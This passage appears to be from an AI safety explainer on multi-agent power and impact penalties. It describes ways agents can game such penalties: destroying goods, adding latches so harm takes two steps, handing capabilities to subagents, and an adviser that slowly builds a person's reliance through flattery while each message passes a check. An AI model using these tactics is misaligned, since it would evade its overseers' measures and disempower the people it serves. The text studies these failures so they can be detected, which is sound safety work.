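Agent j may not be penalized at the step when it destroys the goods either. Li and Dennis measure power relative to the current policy, and j's policy at that step is to destroy the goods, so agent i's expected return is already down to 2. If j could do nothing worse to i, the difference between that return and i's worst-case return is zero.

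When the agents have separate rewards, j loses nothing by doing the damage. When they share a reward, j loses 8 as well, but the damage can still be worthwhile because the penalty counts the same goods at every step. At λ = 0.25, goods within j's reach add 2 to the penalty at each step, so destroying them leaves j better off if they would otherwise be exposed for more than four steps. In Li and Dennis's version, the penalty applies to i, which might then have a reason to throw away its own goods.

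A fall in power that coincides with a lasting fall in i's normal return is a sign that the agent has lowered the measure without becoming safer. A designer can remove the incentive to do this by measuring from a fixed starting point, in this example the 10 that i held at first.

| What j does | Later gap, measured from i's current return | Later gap, measured from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the goods within reach | 8 | 8 |
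| Destroys 8 | at most 2 | 8 to 10 |
| Gives up its access | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed baseline, j can reduce the penalty only by giving up its access, not by destroying the goods. But if j can't reach the last 2, its penalty is the same whether it leaves the goods alone or destroys them. To discourage the damage, the designer needs a separate penalty for harm that j actually does.

### Clinginess and the choice of baseline

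A fixed baseline can penalize j for changes in i's holdings that j did not cause. Suppose a third agent, k, borrows 3 units with i's consent. This leaves i 3 units below the baseline of 10, and j is penalized for the difference. That gives j a reason to stop k from borrowing, or to lock the store against everyone.

Impact measures penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. If the penalty also counts what other agents do, the agent tries to control them, which researchers call clinginess. A clingy agent's return may look excellent in tests because nothing goes missing. The sign of clinginess is that other agents have fewer options when the agent is present than when it is absent.

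If the baseline is what would have happened had j done nothing since the start, j no longer incurs this penalty, because k would have borrowed the 3 units anyway. But this baseline can also let j undo its own help without penalty. Suppose a flood would have destroyed all 10 units and j moved them to safety. Without j, i would have nothing, so j could now take all 10 without making i worse off than the baseline. A penalty on any departure from the baseline, good or bad, would even give j a reason to put the units back in the path of the flood.

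The designer can offset this by rewarding j for as long as the goods stay safe, instead of once for moving them. j then loses task reward if it undoes the rescue. This works only if the task reward covers everything j is supposed to preserve.

Another option is to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the goods safe, so taking them counts as a loss. This baseline handles delayed harm poorly. Suppose j opens a valve that will flood the store an hour later. If the calculation extends far enough ahead, j is penalized for the flood when it opens the valve. But from the next step on, doing nothing also leads to the flood, so closing the valve does not lower j's penalty.

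Other agents' reactions to what j does create a further difficulty. If the penalty counts those reactions, j has a reason to prevent them. If it doesn't, j can provoke or persuade someone else to do the damage. The current-policy baseline falls between these extremes. It doesn't penalize j for k's ordinary borrowing, which lowers both returns equally, but it does count k's predicted response to a deviation by j. It avoids much of the clinginess but allows j to do damage in advance.

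No baseline handles all these cases. A designer can compute the penalty from the current policy and separately compare i's return with what i would earn if j were absent. With this comparison, the designer would detect both the destroyed goods and the restricted machine time. However, it requires extra runs without j, which are impossible if the task can't proceed without j.

### Harm that takes two agents or two steps

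If two agents keep spares of the same part, each has zero one-step power, although the line stops if both fail. The penalty therefore encourages the team to adopt such arrangements. Their safety depends on how the failures are related, but measured power is zero regardless. If each agent fails in 5% of hours, both fail together in 0.25% of hours when the failures are independent, but could do so in as many as 5% if they run the same faulty software, which is no better than having one supplier.

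A designer can find this weakness by making two or more agents deviate together in a test. There are usually too many groups to test them all, so it is better to start with groups whose members could fail for the same reason, such as agents that share a model, a supplier or a network connection. However, the result then depends on the designer thinking of the right reasons.

Agents can also exploit the one-step limit by making a harm take one more step. Suppose j can take goods worth 10 from i's shelf, and i fits a latch that j has to lift first. Agent j's one-step power falls from 10 to zero, so i would give up any amount of task reward below 10λ per step to have the latch. The latch protects the goods against a single wrong move, but it delays an intruder by only one step.

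The designer can detect the problem by measuring power for increasingly long deviations. In this example, the measured power is 0 for one step and 10 for two. If there are too many action sequences to list, the designer can train an adversary to control j for several steps, although this is harder to learn than choosing a single action.

### Passing the capacity on

An agent can also reduce its own measured power by giving the means of harm to someone else. Suppose j holds the only key to i's store and hands it to k. Agent j's power is now zero, but i can lose as much as before. The measure will show that the power has moved if the designer counts k as a co-player, but not if k is a new program or a person outside the simulation.

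*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* examines a related problem in a small grid world. The penalty compares how hard it would be for the agent to earn a certain reward in the current state and in a baseline state. The reward is given when any robot first moves onto a red button. Because the penalty measures only the agent's own ability, the agent could build a second robot and then limit itself so that earning the reward is as hard as in the baseline state. The penalty would then be low, even though the second robot could act freely.

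Li and Dennis's measure can detect some transfers of this kind, because it includes how other agents would react to a deviation. If k always obeys j, an order from j to empty the store lowers i's expected return, so j still has power under the measure. But this works only if the value function is accurate for the states that follow such an order, and those states may never occur in ordinary training. The measure also misses the transfer if k needs two orders before it acts.

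An agent that can create other agents could also exploit a penalty on mean power, because each harmless co-player it adds lowers the mean without protecting i.

The remedy is to list every agent that can affect i and treat those that obey j as part of j. This requires the designer to know who obeys whom and to keep the list up to date. A simple warning sign is that j's power falls while i's overall worst-case loss stays the same.

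### Reliance that grows slowly

An agent's power can also grow after the designer has measured it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an AI adviser that can act only by sending messages to a person. It is a theoretical preprint with proofs and a worked example, but no experiments on people.

In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Oberman's example is someone who starts by checking an assistant's driving directions, gradually stops checking, and a year later can't find the route alone. The person's reliance changes from one round to the next:

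ε_(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(m_t)(1 − ε_t)

The first term makes reliance fade at rate δ. In the second term, η(m_t) is how strongly the adviser's message m_t builds reliance, for example by flattering the person. The factor 1 − ε_t slows further growth when the person already relies heavily on the adviser.

Oberman measures the person's power by guaranteed value, which is the most they can secure whatever messages the adviser sends:

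W_u(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V_u(x, ε)

Here x is the current state, u is what the person values, π is the person's own policy and σ is the adviser's. The calculation holds ε fixed and assumes that a person who doesn't follow the advice also ignores any information in it. To avoid guessing what the person wants, Oberman computes this value for every possible u and treats the whole set as the person's power.

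The adviser's power is the largest change it could make to the person's pattern of states and actions, compared with the person's behavior without it. In a single round, this change is at most ε. Oberman proves that if the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, raising ε never increases any of the person's guaranteed values.

An adviser's power to harm a person can differ from the harm it actually does. Suppose the person can do a valuable task, worth 1 a round, or an easy alternative, worth 0. An adviser that always recommends whatever the person would have chosen anyway causes no loss. But at ε = 0.4 the person can guarantee only 0.6 a round, because the adviser could start recommending the easy alternative.

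### Why a limit checked once can fail

A designer might try to make the adviser safe by checking that ε, the probability that the person follows its advice, is zero at launch, and that no message changes the person's behaviour by more than the current ε. Oberman shows that the second check can never fail, because a message can't have a larger effect than the probability that the person follows it. Reliance can therefore rise from zero to a high level while every message passes.

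Whether the adviser has a reason to build reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. Suppose the adviser's reward is the person's approval, which is higher when the person relies on the adviser more. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it gets 0.1 less approval in the round it is sent. If the person starts with no reliance, the message also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The adviser discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per round, and reliance doesn't fade.

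In a fifteen-round session, a reliance-building message in the first round adds about 0.097 to the adviser's reward over the remaining rounds, which is less than sending it subtracts. In a sixteen-round session it adds about 0.102, which is more than sending it subtracts. The adviser's best policy therefore includes the message in the longer session but not in the shorter one, although its reward function is the same in both.

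The immediate effect of the switch is small. In a sixteen-round session the adviser sends only one such message, and ε reaches 0.01. In a thirty-round session it sends twelve, and ε reaches about 0.11. If the relationship has no end, the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds and stops when ε is about 0.47. By then the person can guarantee only about 0.53 a round. A test made of short sessions would show no reliance-building.

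These numbers depend on parameters that Oberman chose for illustration. Oberman also treats reliance as a single quantity, assumes that it raises approval, and leaves out changes in what the person wants. If reliance didn't raise approval, this adviser would have no reason to build it.

### Caps, resets and repeated measurement

One of the two safeguards Oberman considers is a cap that keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. This limits how much of the guaranteed value the person can lose from then on, but it doesn't undo earlier harm. If a bad outcome is permanent and the adviser pushes towards it in every round, then with ε held at 0.05 the person has only about an 8% chance of avoiding it for 50 rounds.

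The other safeguard is to end the session and reset reliance to zero before building it becomes worthwhile for the agent. In the example, a reset every fifteen rounds removes the incentive to build reliance but not the ability. A reset gives less protection if people carry their trust into the next session. Both safeguards have drawbacks, since a cap also limits helpful advice and a reset discards useful memory.

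Li and Dennis's measure would miss most of the loss in this example. Both of the adviser's usual messages recommend the easy alternative, so its normal behaviour is already close to the worst it can do. While the adviser is building reliance, its one-step power is zero. After it stops, one more reliance-building message would lower the person's future value by about 0.1, compared with the 20 they could have earned alone. Meanwhile, their guaranteed value has fallen from 20 to about 10.5.

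To detect this, a designer has to include reliance in the state, measure repeatedly during long relationships, and compare the results with what the person could have achieved alone at the start. Using the person's current ability as the baseline would hide any skills they have lost through lack of practice, and Oberman notes that neither a cap nor a reset restores those skills. Occasional tests without the adviser would reveal the loss, but the person has to go without useful help during them.
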